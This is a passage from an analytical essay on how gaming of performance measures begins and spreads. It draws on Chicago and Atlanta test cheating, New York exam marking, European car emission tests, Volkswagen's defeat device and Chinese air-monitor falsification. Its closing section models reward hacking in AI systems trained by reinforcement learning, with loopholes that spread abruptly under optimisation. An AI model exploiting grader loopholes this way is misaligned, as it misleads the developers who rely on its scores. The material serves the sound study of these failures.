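If this fixed cost is F, and a = 1 and b = 3, a manager with a quota of q bears a cost of q²/2 by working honestly and 3q²/8, plus F, by using the least costly mixture of work and lies. The manager therefore gains from lying only if the saving, q²/8, is more than F. If F is 1,500, lying would save 1,485 at a quota of 109, so the manager stays honest. At 110 it would save 1,512.5, so the manager lies, and false output jumps from zero to 27.5 units. Real output falls from 109 to 82.5, although the proxy rises by one.

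A change in opportunity can cause the same jump. If the quota stays at 109 but a colleague's tip lowers F to 1,400, false output goes from nothing to 27.25. Harder work can also cause a jump. The saving is a²q²/(2(a + b)), so with F unchanged, a manager who finds honest output twice as hard (a = 2) starts lying at a quota of 62. An observer can therefore infer very little about the cause of a jump from its size.

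The table gives false output per manager at different quotas. The last column is for a large group of managers whose fixed costs are spread evenly between 1,000 and 2,000.

| Quota | No fixed cost | F = 1,500 for everyone | F between 1,000 and 2,000 (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 22.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 25 | 0 | 6.3 |
| 110 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 14.1 |
| 120 | 30 | 30 | 24 |
| 130 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 32.5 |

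No manager in the mixed group takes a small step, yet the group's average rises smoothly. So figures for a whole industry or school district can rise gradually even if every individual in it changed abruptly.

A loophole is *divisible* if people can use it a little at a time, and *all-or-nothing* if most of the effort and risk comes with the first use. Soviet managers used a divisible loophole when they counted a few days of next month's output toward this month's total. A scheme that needed a dozen accomplices was all-or-nothing.

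### Chicago classrooms

A teacher who changes even one answer after a test takes a serious risk. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt looked for this kind of cheating in Chicago's public schools between 1993 and 2000. They had every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave on the city's multiple-choice reading and maths tests, but not the answer sheets themselves.

They combined two signs of cheating. The first was a class whose scores rose sharply one year and then barely rose, or even fell, the next. This pattern suggests cheating because pupils keep much of what a good teacher has taught them, but learn nothing from answers that someone else filled in. The second was odd patterns of answers, such as many pupils giving the same run of answers, or a class getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

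Strange answers and erratic scores can each appear by chance, and in ordinary classes the two were nearly unrelated. But among the classes with the strangest answers, the share with erratic scores was much higher. Jacob and Levitt used the excess over what ordinary classes would predict as their estimate of cheating. For example, if the pattern in ordinary classes predicts 70 erratic classes among the 1,000 with the strangest answers, and there are actually 200, then about 130 of them probably cheated. By this method, Jacob and Levitt estimated that between 3.4 and 5.6 percent of classes cheated on at least one test each year, depending on the thresholds they used for "strange" and "erratic".

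In 2002 the school system let them check the method by retesting more than 100 classes under supervision a few weeks after the official test. The classes they most suspected had gained 28.8 points in reading since the previous year, twice the city average. On the retest, those classes lost 16.2 points. Classes with large gains but normal answers kept nearly all of their gains.

The method misses most small cases of cheating. Jacob and Levitt tested it by altering real answers on a computer. When they corrected three answers for a quarter of a class, they detected the change only 4 percent of the time. When they corrected six answers for half the class, they detected it less than 60 percent of the time. So if a teacher began by fixing an answer or two and fixed more each year, the data would probably show no cheating for several years and then serious cheating that seemed to start suddenly.

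Until 1996, the scores were mainly a way for parents and teachers to see how a child was doing. Then the city began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15 percent of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it could close a school that did not improve and dismiss or reassign its staff. Pupils in some grades also had to reach a minimum score to move up a year. Across all classes, the increase in cheating was too small to rule out chance. But in weak classes (one standard deviation below the average), the two policies raised the chance of cheating on a given test by 0.43 and 0.65 percentage points, large increases compared with the average rate of 1.1 percent. Cheating did not change significantly in strong classes.

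This is better evidence for pressure than a simple before-and-after comparison, because weak and strong classes in the same city and years faced different stakes. But it does not show whether gaming increases gradually with pressure or starts only above a threshold. Few pupils in strong classes were at risk of repeating a year, and their schools were in little danger of probation, so the pressure on their teachers hardly changed. Those teachers should have behaved much as before in either case.

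The higher stakes introduced in 1996 added to cheating that already existed in at least some Chicago schools. Jacob and Levitt cite an audit from the mid-1980s in which 23 suspect schools did much worse on a controlled retest than 17 comparison schools.

Opportunity also mattered. Cheating was 65 percent less likely in classes with two grades, where it was more awkward because each grade sat a different test with its own correct answers. Teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50 percent more likely to cheat than those who swapped classes. This comparison is weaker because only third-grade teachers tested their own pupils, so something else about third grade could explain the difference. The age of the test seems not to have mattered, since teachers cheated about as much on a new version as on one the city had used before.

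Much of the effort and risk of cheating may also come with the first test. A class that cheated on exactly one of the other three tests was about ten times as likely to cheat on the remaining one as a class that had cheated on none. One explanation is that a teacher who has already taken out the answer sheets and accepted the risk can easily alter the next test too. But the same pattern would appear if a few teachers were much less honest than the rest.

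### New York's exit exams

Marking an essay generously is much easier. Pupils in New York State have to pass Regents exams in five core subjects to graduate from high school, and for many years teachers at the pupils' own schools marked them. The main pass mark is 65 out of 100, though 55 used to be enough for a lesser diploma that the state gradually withdrew for most pupils. Andrews (2016) reported that pupils were five times as likely to score 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history.

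Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, studied 1.6 million of these exams from New York City between 2004 and 2010. They fitted a smooth curve to the scores away from the pass marks, then compared it with the actual number of scores just below and just above each mark. Teachers had pushed about 6 percent of all scores over a pass mark, including about 44 percent of those that would otherwise have fallen just short.

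Teachers can use this loophole in small steps, since a marker can add one point to one essay. In English, one extra essay point usually added four points to the final score, so a 61 needed one change to pass and a 60 needed two. Dee and colleagues conclude from the pattern of scores that teachers were much more reluctant to raise a 60. In June 2001 the chemistry exam consisted entirely of multiple-choice questions, so a teacher would have had to change a student's answer rather than their own judgment of it. Scores still bunched at the pass marks, but significantly less than in similar exams.

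If gaming starts easily, most people should do some of it. Dee and colleagues found that most schools did, with no sizeable group having a rate near zero. A school at the 10th percentile lifted 24 percent of its near misses, and one at the 90th percentile lifted 56 percent. A school's rate in a subject tended to persist from one three-year period to the next if the same teachers stayed, but hardly persisted if they had all left. This suggests that particular groups of teachers had their own habits, though the data do not show who had learned from whom.

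Official pressure mattered surprisingly little. In 2001 and 2002, before the federal and city accountability systems, teachers lifted 60.0 percent of near misses. In 2008–2010, with both systems in force, they lifted 42.4 percent. Schools that had missed their federal targets the year before lifted near misses at about the same rate as schools that had met them (44.1 against 43.8 percent). In an experiment, the city randomly chose schools that could earn up to $3,000 for each staff member, partly for good Regents results. Teachers in those schools lifted 41.3 percent of near misses, against 44.2 percent in schools without the offer. Because of the random choice, this is the strongest single test of pressure in any of the school studies, and it showed no increase in gaming.

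Teachers did respond to what was at stake for pupils. As the lesser diploma disappeared, the bunching at 55 faded and the bunching at 65 grew. Scores bunched only slightly at 75 and 85, which some colleges and advanced courses require. Dee and colleagues think many teachers acted out of sympathy for pupils who would otherwise fail by a point or two. So teachers felt a kind of pressure, but it came from the pupils' situation, and the officials who designed bonuses and school grades had no control over it.

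Then the opportunity disappeared in stages. Until 2011, state rules required schools to re-mark maths and science papers that scored between 60 and 64, which gave teachers an official reason to look again at near misses. In May 2011, three months after the *Wall Street Journal* exposed the bunching, the state banned re-marking in all subjects. In 2012 some schools joined a pilot in which teachers from other schools marked the papers at central sites, and by June 2013 this was compulsory for every school in the city. The table shows the share of near misses that teachers lifted over the 65 mark each June.

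| | Pilot schools | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 73% | 62% |
| 2011, after the ban on re-marking | 17% | 13% |
| 2012, central marking in pilot schools only | 0.4% | 12% |
| 2013, central marking everywhere | none | none |

Pupils needed their 65 as much in 2013 as in 2010, so a fall in pressure cannot explain these results. The newspaper story may have contributed to the large drop in 2011, because teachers now knew that outsiders could see the bunching. The 2012 difference between the pilot schools and the others is harder to explain this way, since both groups had the same publicity and the same ban. The city did not choose the pilot schools at random, but their earlier test results were similar to those of other schools. Dee and colleagues also point to the absence of bunching in the city's tests for grades 3 to 8, which had high stakes and central marking throughout.

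The study is less informative about how gaming starts, because gaming was already widespread in the earliest data and the state has held these exams since 1878. Removing the opportunity ended the gaming, which shows that the opportunity was necessary. But teachers did not necessarily start when they first got the opportunity, because the value of a pass also changed over the years.

The risk a teacher takes by cheating at all may explain why accountability seems to have mattered in Chicago and not in New York. Erasing answers is plainly cheating and could end a teacher's career, so a teacher might need a strong reason to do it. Sympathy may be enough for a teacher to reread an essay and add a point, since that can be called a judgment. This explanation is only plausible, because the studies differ in too many other ways. Chicago's schools faced possible closure, and Jacob and Levitt would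 have missed most cheating as small as a single extra point.

### Car emissions and Volkswagen's software

Carmakers in Europe used many small allowances in the official test for carbon dioxide (CO2), while Volkswagen used a single piece of software to get its diesel cars through the American test for nitrogen oxides.

A car's official CO2 figure comes from a laboratory test. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) compared these figures with fuel use on the road for about 1.3 million cars in eight European countries. Road emissions were 8 percent above the official figure for new cars in 2001 and 39 percent above it in 2017. Over the same period, the official average for new cars in the EU fell from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre. Together, these numbers imply road emissions of about 184 grams per kilometre in 2001 and 165 in 2017. The official average therefore fell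 by 51 grams while road emissions fell by about 18, so nearly two thirds of the official improvement did not occur on the road.

Some of this has innocent causes. Testers switch off the air conditioning, for example, and engines that stop at red lights save more fuel in the laboratory than in traffic. But most of the growth came from how manufacturers handled the test, according to studies that Tietge and colleagues cite. One study attributes more than half of the difference between laboratory and road to tolerances in the laboratory procedure. Another attributes more than a third to manufacturers' figures for driving resistance, which were lower than those independent organisations measured. A manufacturer could exploit the loophole in part by using only some of these allowances.

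The gap between cars' official and real-world CO2 emissions grew faster as pressure on manufacturers rose. Official emissions fell by about 1 percent a year under voluntary targets, and by about 3 percent a year after the EU set binding limits with penalties in 2009. However, an earlier report by the ICCT, a research organisation, dates the gap's rapid growth from 2007, two years before the limits. Manufacturers may have been preparing for them, but the data cannot confirm this.

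For individual models, the difference between road and laboratory results jumped when a new generation came out, then stayed roughly level until the next one. The Volkswagen Golf's difference jumped after a redesign in 2009, while the Škoda Octavia's caught up only with its third generation in 2013. Averaged over many models, these steps form a smooth slope, as in the last column of the first table. But the steps don't prove that there was a fixed cost. A new generation needs a new test certificate, so a manufacturer can use the allowances only when it has something new to test, which would produce steps even if it could use them in any amount.

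After 2015 the divergence stopped growing. Tietge and colleagues suggest that pressure had eased, because manufacturers had met the 2015 target early and the next was not due until 2020. They also suggest that most of the allowances may have been used up, that the Volkswagen scandal had made manufacturers more careful, and that fewer buyers were choosing diesels, which have a larger divergence than petrol cars. All of these happened within a few years of each other, so the averages do not show how much each contributed.

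The EU then brought in a stricter test. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge, 2024), as quoted by Rinnovabili, found that road emissions in 2018 were 7.7 percent above the official figure under the new test, compared with 32.7 percent under the old one. By 2022 the gap under the new test had grown to 14.1 percent. Clean Energy Wire (2024) reported that official emissions fell by about 7.3 percent over those years, while road emissions fell by only 2.3 percent. The new test removed much of the opportunity for gaming, but the gap began to grow again from a lower level, much as school scores do after a change of test.

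Volkswagen admitted in its plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice that its engineers had designed software to recognise the standard American emissions test. During the test, the software kept the car's nitrogen oxide emissions within the limit. On the road, it switched to another mode, and the car emitted up to 35 times as much as the standard allowed. Under American law, such software is a "defeat device", and a car that has one cannot get the certificate it needs for sale. A manufacturer that cheated only slightly would have run the same risk of losing its certificate, so it had little reason to limit its cheating.

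The pressure came from a stricter US limit on nitrogen oxides, adopted in 1998 and fully in force from the 2007 model year. By about 2006, supervisors in engine development had realised that they could not design a diesel that met the limit and that enough Americans would buy. The larger Audi engines used a fluid to break down nitrogen oxides and could have met the limit honestly, but carrying enough fluid to do so on the road would have meant a bigger tank and a smaller boot.

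Volkswagen's engineers took the idea for the software from Audi, which belonged to the same group. In May 2006 one of them warned colleagues by email that they could "absolutely not" use it in its existing form for the American project. Others objected that autumn. At a meeting in November a supervisor decided to go ahead and told those present, in effect, not to get caught. After another argument in October 2007, a different supervisor let the project continue. Nobody seems to have held such a meeting before telling the first small lie in a Soviet factory or adding the first point to an essay's score. People argue over an all-or-nothing loophole because they have to make the whole decision at once.

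Volkswagen's cheating began abruptly, but it was not a sudden outbreak as defined earlier, because the limit had become much stricter. It is also hard to attribute to unusual dishonesty in the company. For years the CO2 divergence of the Volkswagen group's cars was below the market average, so Volkswagen, which took the biggest single step, had apparently used the small allowances less than many of its rivals. The comparison is loose, since the pollutants, tests and regulators were all different, but it suggests that a company's record on small loopholes is a poor guide to whether it will exploit a large one.

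### What would tell them apart

Gaming needs both pressure and opportunity, so whichever arrives last will look like the cause. At Volkswagen the method was already available at Audi, and the strict limit added the pressure. In Chicago teachers had always had access to the answer sheets, and the new stakes in 1996 led more of them to use it. In New York pupils needed a pass throughout the reforms, so the change in marking decided the outcome. Studying only one of these cases could easily suggest a general rule that another contradicts.

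A fair test would vary either pressure or opportunity while holding the other constant. The New York pay experiment varied pressure and the 2012 pilot varied opportunity, but both began when gaming was already common. To study when gaming starts, researchers would need the reverse of the pilot, in which places relax their checks at different times while the stakes stay the same and a yearly audit measures gaming. Washington's police department could have been one such place if anyone had published yearly counts of its downgraded reports.

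The size of the smallest lies would show whether a loophole is divisible, meaning that people can exploit it a little at a time. If it is, an accurate audit should find many people who misreport by a trivial amount. If it can only be exploited on a large scale, the audit should find honest people and serious cheats, with hardly anyone in between. Jacob and Levitt could not look for this pattern because their method misses small cases of cheating. They point out that they could have studied erasures if they had had the answer sheets. Counting the erasures in each class might have revealed the smaller cases.

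A fall in pressure would also help show whether F is a one-time cost or a recurring risk. If F is a one-time cost, such as writing software, a manager who started to lie at a quota of 110 will go on lying if the quota drops back to 100, because the software already exists and lying still saves 1,250 a year. False output falls only from 27.5 to 25, though the same manager was honest at 100 before. If F is a risk that recurs every year, such as an inspection, the manager will return to honesty when the quota falls to 109.

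The data on Europe's cars come close to such a test, because pressure probably eased after 2015 and the divergence stayed near 40 percent instead of shrinking. But cars already on sale kept their old certificates, and manufacturers may have launched fewer new models while they waited for the new vehicle test. In that case, the divergence would likely stay level whether or not manufacturers had stopped gaming.

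## What totals and scandal dates can hide

Most published figures on gaming are averages or totals. These can rise smoothly even when the individual records behind them jump, as the average for Europe's cars did.

### A smooth average made of jumps

Suppose a state has 1,000 schools, all honest at first. Each year a tenth of the schools that are still honest start cheating, and each school that cheats scores 20 points higher from then on. Pupils learn no more than before. In the first year 100 schools start cheating, which raises the state average by 100 × 20/1,000 = 2.0 points. In the second year 90 of the other 900 start, so 190 schools cheat and the total rise is 3.8 points. Another 81 start in the third year, which brings the total rise to 5.4 points. After n years the total rise is 20 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) points.

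Each cheating school's scores stay flat except for a single jump of 20 points, but the state average rises gradually. It would rise in the same way if all 1,000 schools had cheated a little, adding 2.0 points in the first year, 3.8 by the second and 5.4 by the third. Someone who saw only the average might well think that cheating was gradually increasing in every school, when 729 of the 1,000 were still honest in year 3.

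In this example, no school learns from another. Suppose instead that 10 schools cheat at the outset, and that an honest school's chance of starting to cheat in any year equals the share of schools that cheated the year before. The table compares the two states.

| Year | Schools cheating, no copying | Rise in average | Schools cheating, with copying | Rise in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.0 | 20 | 0.4 |
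| 2 | 190 | 3.8 | 39 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 271 | 5.4 | 77 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 344 | 6.9 | 149 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 410 | 8.2 | 275 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 469 | 9.4 | 474 | 9.5 |
| 7 | 522 | 10.4 | 724 | 14.5 |
| 8 | 570 | 11.4 | 924 | 18.5 |

Copying makes the curve S-shaped. The average hardly moves for three years, gains 5 points in year 7 alone, and then levels off because few honest schools remain. An inspector who visited both states only in year 6 would find them almost identical.

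An S-shaped average is weak evidence that schools copy gaming from one another. Suppose each school starts gaming its tests when pressure reaches a certain level, and for most schools that level is somewhere in the middle of the range. If the state raises the pressure by the same amount every year, a few schools will start early, many in the middle years and a few at the end. The average will then follow an S-shaped curve even if no school copies another.

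Records for each school would show whether scores rose suddenly or gradually, at least for large amounts of cheating. A school's honest results vary by several points from year to year, which is enough to hide an extra 2 points but not a jump of 20. The records would also show the order in which schools started cheating. If schools are copying each other, the next to start should have some link to those already cheating, such as a principal who has moved from one to the other. If they are responding to pressure, the next should be those with the hardest targets, wherever they are.

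### Atlanta

On 5 July 2011 the governor of Georgia announced that 178 teachers and principals in Atlanta's public schools had cheated on a state test. The announcement, *Deal releases findings of Atlanta school probe* (Office of Governor Nathan Deal, 2011), dated the first cheating to 2001 or earlier, although the scandal seemed sudden to most people outside the city.

The state's special investigators, Wilson, Bowers and Hyde, give the full account in *Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools*. They conducted more than 2,100 interviews and found cheating on the spring 2009 test in 44 of the 56 schools they examined. Of the 178 people they named, 82 confessed. Teachers pointed to correct answers during the test, and groups of staff met afterwards to erase wrong answers and fill in the right ones.

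| Date | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | A new superintendent, Beverly Hall, introduces yearly score targets | Pressure rises |
| 2001 | Earliest organised misconduct the investigators found; a newspaper questions the year's gains | Onset (at the latest) and first public doubts |
| 2005–2008 | Scores leap at different schools in different years | Spread |
| December 2005 – January 2006 | The district receives three complaints about Parks Middle School | Internal warning |
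| May 2006 | An investigator hired by the district confirms that Parks coached pupils on the actual topic of a writing test | Internal warning |
| June 2009 | A state agency reports that someone changed pupils' answers on a 2008 retest at Deerwood Academy | First official finding |
| February 2010 | The state releases a count of erasures on the 2009 test | Exposure |
| July 2011 | The governor announces the investigators' findings | Exposure |

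In 2001, the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* reported that almost half of the city's 68 elementary schools had gained 30 or more percentage points in at least one subject and grade, which raised serious doubts about the gains. The district credited better teaching and did not investigate.

The investigators reviewed results from 2004 onwards for the schools under suspicion. At F. L. Stanton Elementary, the share of pupils who exceeded the state standard in maths rose by 42 points between 2004 and 2005. At Parks, the share of eighth-graders who passed maths rose from 24 percent in 2005 to 86 percent in 2006. At Peyton Forest Elementary, the share who exceeded the standard in English rose by 51 points between 2006 and 2007. A citywide average would have combined these gains, as in the worked example. Not every school fit the example neatly, since East Lake Elementary had large gains in both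 2005 and 2008. A large gain does not prove cheating by itself, and the gains the investigators listed were the most striking ones.

Scores at Parks jumped at once, but the number of people involved in the cheating grew slowly. A new principal arrived in the autumn of 2005 and recruited two teachers to change answers the following spring. One of them recalled working with one colleague in 2006 and six in 2009. Even school-level records can therefore mislead, because they show when the cheating became effective but not how many people took part.

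Cheating also seems to have spread between schools. According to an early complaint, the principal of Parks told staff that elementary schools were cheating and that Parks would keep looking bad unless it cheated too. The principal of another middle school noticed that pupils arrived with high scores although many were several grades behind. False scores at one school can therefore put pressure on the next school to cheat, even if nobody there learns a new way to do it.

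Clearer evidence comes from 2010, when the district moved a principal whom the investigators held responsible for cheating at Cook Elementary. The erasure count flags any class whose number of answers changed from wrong to right is more than three standard deviations above the state average. At Cook, the share of flagged classes fell from 40.7 percent in 2009 to 5 percent in 2010. At the principal's new school, BEST Academy, it rose from 3.9 to 19.4 percent. The monitors the state sent to Cook may explain part of the fall there, but it sent none to BEST, so they cannot explain the rise. Most other schools with few flagged classes in 2009 still had few in 2010.

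Wilson and colleagues blamed the cheating mostly on pressure. Hall replaced 90 percent of the principals during her tenure, and each year's targets were higher than the previous year's results. If 60 percent of fourth-graders met the standard, the next year's target might be 63. A school that had cheated therefore had to beat its own false score, as in the example of the police precinct. Although people who confessed to cheating had a reason to blame their superiors, their accounts came from many schools and agreed with each other.

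The investigators also wrote that teachers turned to cheating after "a few years of increases" had put the targets out of reach, which fits the view that gaming comes late. Their own dates only partly support this. The first misconduct they found came two years after Hall's arrival, and the cheating at Parks began in the new principal's first spring of testing.

### How the count of schools grew

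Official counts of suspect schools grew much faster than the cheating. The state's June 2009 report concerned one school. In August 2010 a commission set up by Atlanta's school board singled out 12, and in June 2011 the special investigators reported 44. The last two counts concern the same test, from spring 2009.

The difference came from how each inquiry looked for cheating. The commission's statisticians compared 58 suspect Atlanta schools with one another instead of with the whole state, so only the worst stood out. Its interviewers questioned teachers without the erasure data, and nobody confessed. The state's investigators used the data in their interviews. A count of known cases always depends partly on how people search for them, a problem Harrison also faced with the Soviet waves of fraud.

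District officials argued that cheating was not widespread, using their own chart to compare each school's average erasures with its change in scores between 2008 and 2009. In many schools with a lot of erasures, scores had not risen. But a school average can hide a few classes with extreme numbers of erasures, and the comparison works only if the 2008 scores were honest. If a school added 20 false points in both years, the cheating would add nothing to its change in scores. The officials later conceded to Wilson and colleagues that the analysis meant nothing if there had been cheating in 2008.

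The erasure analysis covers all schools for only two years. At Parks it flagged 89.5 percent of classes in 2009 and 4 percent in 2010, after the state had published the first results. This is strong evidence that cheating there fell within a year. It doesn't show whether cheating had built up slowly or quickly since 2001, because for the earlier years the investigators had only testimony, documents and the test scores.

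### China's air monitors

A new way of collecting data can also make old misreporting look like a new event. In the early 2010s, local officials in China collected their own cities' air pollution readings and sent them to the central government, which judged the officials partly by the results. The officials could leave out the worst hours or report a lower number. The central government then had stations send it their readings automatically in real time.

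Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, collected the exact date of the switch in 123 cities with 654 monitoring stations. The first group of cities had to switch by 1 January 2013 and the second by 1 January 2014. The researchers used a *regression discontinuity* design, which fits one trend to the readings before the switch and another to those after it, then measures the gap between the two trends on the day of the switch. True pollution varies with weather and season, but there is no reason for it to jump on the day a city changes how it submits its data. A jump in the reported figures is therefore an estimate of how much pollution officials had been hiding just before the switch.

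Reported levels of PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across, rose by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 percent of the average level after the switch. Reported levels stayed higher over the following year. Satellite measurements of haze, which local officials could not alter, showed no sudden change.

A seasonal rise is unlikely to explain the jump, although both deadlines fell in midwinter, when China's air is at its worst. Greenstone and colleagues adjusted for month and weather, and after the same adjustment the estimated break in the satellite data was zero. The stations also kept their existing PM10 equipment and method. New rules required readings for at least 20 hours a day instead of 12, but the researchers found that this change could not have caused the jump.

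Cities underreported by about a third on average, but the average again hides large differences. Of the 74 cities with enough data for a separate estimate, 33 had a statistically significant jump. In 12 cities the estimate exceeded 75 micrograms, more than twice the average. Underreporting was greater in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air.

The study can show the day this kind of misreporting ended but not when it began, because the jump would be the same size whether a city had been lowering its figures for eight years or for a month. The station data start in 2011, but city leaders' evaluations had depended partly on environmental goals since 2005, according to *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026). Earlier studies cited by Greenstone and colleagues had found suspicious breaks in cities' pollution figures at an official threshold. These breaks show that some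 cities manipulated their figures close to the threshold, but not when they started or how much they altered figures on other days. Similarly, the drop in scores when the American district changed its test in 1987 could not show how long scores had been inflated.

Greenstone and colleagues estimated the true PM10 levels before the switch. They trained a neural network to predict PM10 from satellite readings and weather, using the later data, when reported PM10 was more reliable. For the earlier period, the network predicted levels 29 percent higher on average than the cities had reported. The same method could date the start of misreporting if the station data went back to a time when officials had no reason to cheat.

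Automation did not permanently end misreporting. Some officials sprayed water near the sensors, and in Xi'an they stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016 the central government put six private firms in charge of running the stations. Fisman and colleagues found that cities then began to favour the firms that ran their monitors when awarding other contracts. The chance that a city had given its monitoring firm such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 percent. After a city signed such a contract, its reported pollution fell, but satellite estimates did not change.

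This evidence comes closer to showing when the gaming began, because the contracts are dated and satellites took measurements before and after them. It also bears on the role of pressure, because leaders young enough to be eligible for promotion increased such contracts after the reform, while those who would be 58 or older at the next National People's Congress did not, although both had the same opportunity. The dating is still rough because cities chose when to sign, satellite estimates are much less precise than ground-station readings, and a firm may have started lowering readings earlier in the hope of winning a contract.

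### The data that would date a case

To establish whether gaming began suddenly or gradually, researchers would need records for each school, office or station, because the two patterns can look the same in an average. They would also need an audit measure that starts before the rewards and penalties do. If the official figures are already inflated in the audit's first year, later growth in the gap between the two measures won't include the gaming that came before. Researchers would also need to know when the rewards, penalties and checks changed, preferably with changes at different times in different places.

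| Case | Records for each unit | Audit measure from before the incentive | Dated change in stakes | Dated change in checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago classrooms | Pupils' answers, 1993–2000 | No | 1996 | No |
| New York exit exams | Individual exam scores | No | Yes, including a randomised bonus | 2011–2013 |
| Soviet plan fraud | Only frauds that came to officials' attention | No | 1959, in Riazan | 1946 decree |
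| Crime in England and Wales | National totals | Victim survey since the early 1980s | 2010 | 2007 and after 2014 |
| CO2 from European cars | Individual models | Road data from 2001, before the binding limits | 2009 | New test, in use by 2018 |
| Atlanta schools | Erasures by class, 2009 and 2010 | No | 1999 | 2010 |
| Chinese air monitors | Station readings from 2011 | No, because station data start too late | 2005 | 2013–2014 and 2016 |

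The European car data are the closest to complete, because they follow individual models and the road figures begin eight years before the binding limits. But the official figures were already too favourable in 2001, and carmakers had voluntary targets before the limits, so the data may miss the first small steps. The audit measure for England and Wales covers a longer period, but the national totals can't show whether recording got slightly worse in every police force or a few forces stopped recording properly.

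Chicago has the best records of individual classes from before and after a rise in stakes, but no continuous audit measure. The dates of New York's changes to its checks are very well documented, but the New York data begin too late to show how gaming started. The Soviet files describe individual frauds in detail but leave out the managers nobody reported, so they cannot show what share of managers cheated in any year.

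The Washington police department's unread logs may contain some of the missing records. A count of reclassified offences by district and month would show whether reclassification rose everywhere at once or appeared first in one district and then in others, perhaps following commanders as they transferred.

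## What carries over to AI systems trained against a score

A developer who trains an AI system against a score faces much the same problem as an education authority that judges schools by test results. But the developer can save a copy of the system at every stage, read thousands of its answers and repeat the training. Nobody could do that with Atlanta's schools, so AI training offers some of the best data on how gaming develops.

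### Training and selection

A language model assigns some probability to every possible answer to a prompt. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model generates several answers, a grader scores them, and the training software adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The grader can be a program that tests computer code, or a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. GRPO, a widely used method, compares each answer's score with the scores of the other answers to the same prompt, so the model learns nothing from a prompt if all its answers score the same.

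Every grader leaves something out. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a flawed grader may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score.

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and use the score only to choose among its answers. They generate n answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score.

Training for more steps, choosing from more answers and letting the model drift further from its starting point all increase the pressure. Developers often limit drift by subtracting a penalty from the score when the model's probabilities move away from their starting values, so a smaller penalty lets the model drift further towards whatever scores well. The usual measure of drift is the *KL divergence*, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Picking the best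 of n answers produces a divergence of about ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for the best of 10 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000, so researchers can compare selection and training on one scale.

Training steps take time, but they count as pressure here because each one moves the model further towards a high score, even if the grader never changes. A teacher, by contrast, is under no more pressure after another year at constant stakes.

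### How a rare loophole takes over

Suppose a model can either answer honestly or use a loophole that earns 1 point more. At the start it uses the loophole with probability p. Training looks for the share s of loophole answers that makes the average reward, minus the penalty for drift, as large as possible:

s − D/β

Here D is the divergence from the starting model and β is the strength of optimisation. A large β means a weak tie to the starting model. With only two kinds of answer,

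D = s·ln(s/p) + (1 − s)·ln((1 − s)/(1 − p))

The best share is the one at which a little more use of the loophole would add as much penalty as reward. This happens where ln(s/(1 − s)) − ln(p/(1 − p)) = β, or

s/(1 − s) = p/(1 − p) · e^β

The left side is the odds of the loophole, the number of loophole answers for each honest one. Each extra unit of β multiplies these odds by e, about 2.7.

| Optimisation strength β | Share of answers using the loophole, p = 0.02 | Share of answers using the loophole, p = one in a million |
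|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 13% | 0.0007% |
| 4 | 53% | 0.005% |
| 6 | 89% | 0.04% |
| 8 | 98% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 2% |
| 12 | over 99.9% | 14% |
| 14 | over 99.9% | 55% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 90% |

The more common loophole goes from 10 to 90 percent of answers between β = 1.7 and β = 6.1, and the rare one between β = 11.6 and β = 16.0. Both transitions are 4.4 units wide, so the rare loophole takes over at the same rate but becomes visible later. A developer who read 1,000 answers at β = 6 would probably not see the rare loophole once.

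Still, the rare loophole will look more abrupt to a developer who thinks in proportions. β has to more than triple for the common loophole to go from 10 to 90 percent, while an increase of 38 percent is enough for the rare one. A developer who has already raised β from 1 to 11 without seeing a problem may consider going on to 16 a modest step.

The formula gives the share at which training settles for a given tie to the starting model, but not how long it takes to get there. During a run, training can strengthen a loophole only when the model happens to use it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a language model the company released in November 2026, gives an equation for this. If L is the natural logarithm of the odds, then

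dL/dt = c·s·(1 − s)

where c depends on the learning rate and on how much better the loophole scores than other answers. When s is tiny, the right side is tiny too, and almost nothing happens.

Solving the equation shows how much longer a rare loophole takes to become common. With time measured in units of 1/c, a loophole that starts at 2 percent takes about 43 units to reach 10 percent and another 27 to reach 90 percent. A loophole that starts at one in a million takes about a million units to reach 10 percent, and its rise from there to 90 percent, which takes the same 27 units, would look like a vertical line on a graph of the whole run.

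This sometimes overestimates the wait, because c can change. Reflection AI measures the loophole's advantage relative to the spread of scores among answers to the same prompt. If hardly any other answer scores well, a rare success has a larger relative advantage, and training strengthens it faster.

The equation also describes an average, and a loophole this rare may never turn up. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), a study of 325 training runs on programming problems, collected more than 19.3 million answers, or about 59,000 per run. A trick with a one-in-a-million chance per answer would have only about a 6 percent chance of appearing in a run of that size. Reflection AI's main training campaign generated more than 100 million answers, so the same trick would come up about 100 times even if training never made it more likely. Small trial runs can therefore miss loopholes that will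 turn up in a large one.

### Smooth curves and abrupt shifts

Older experiments on AI systems gave conflicting results about the shape of the failure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges so that they could audit any number of answers. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences. As they optimised harder against a small model, the gold score rose smoothly and then fell smoothly. The rise roughly followed the square root of the divergence from the original model, so real gains became steadily harder to get, with the first unit of divergence bringing as much improvement as the next three.

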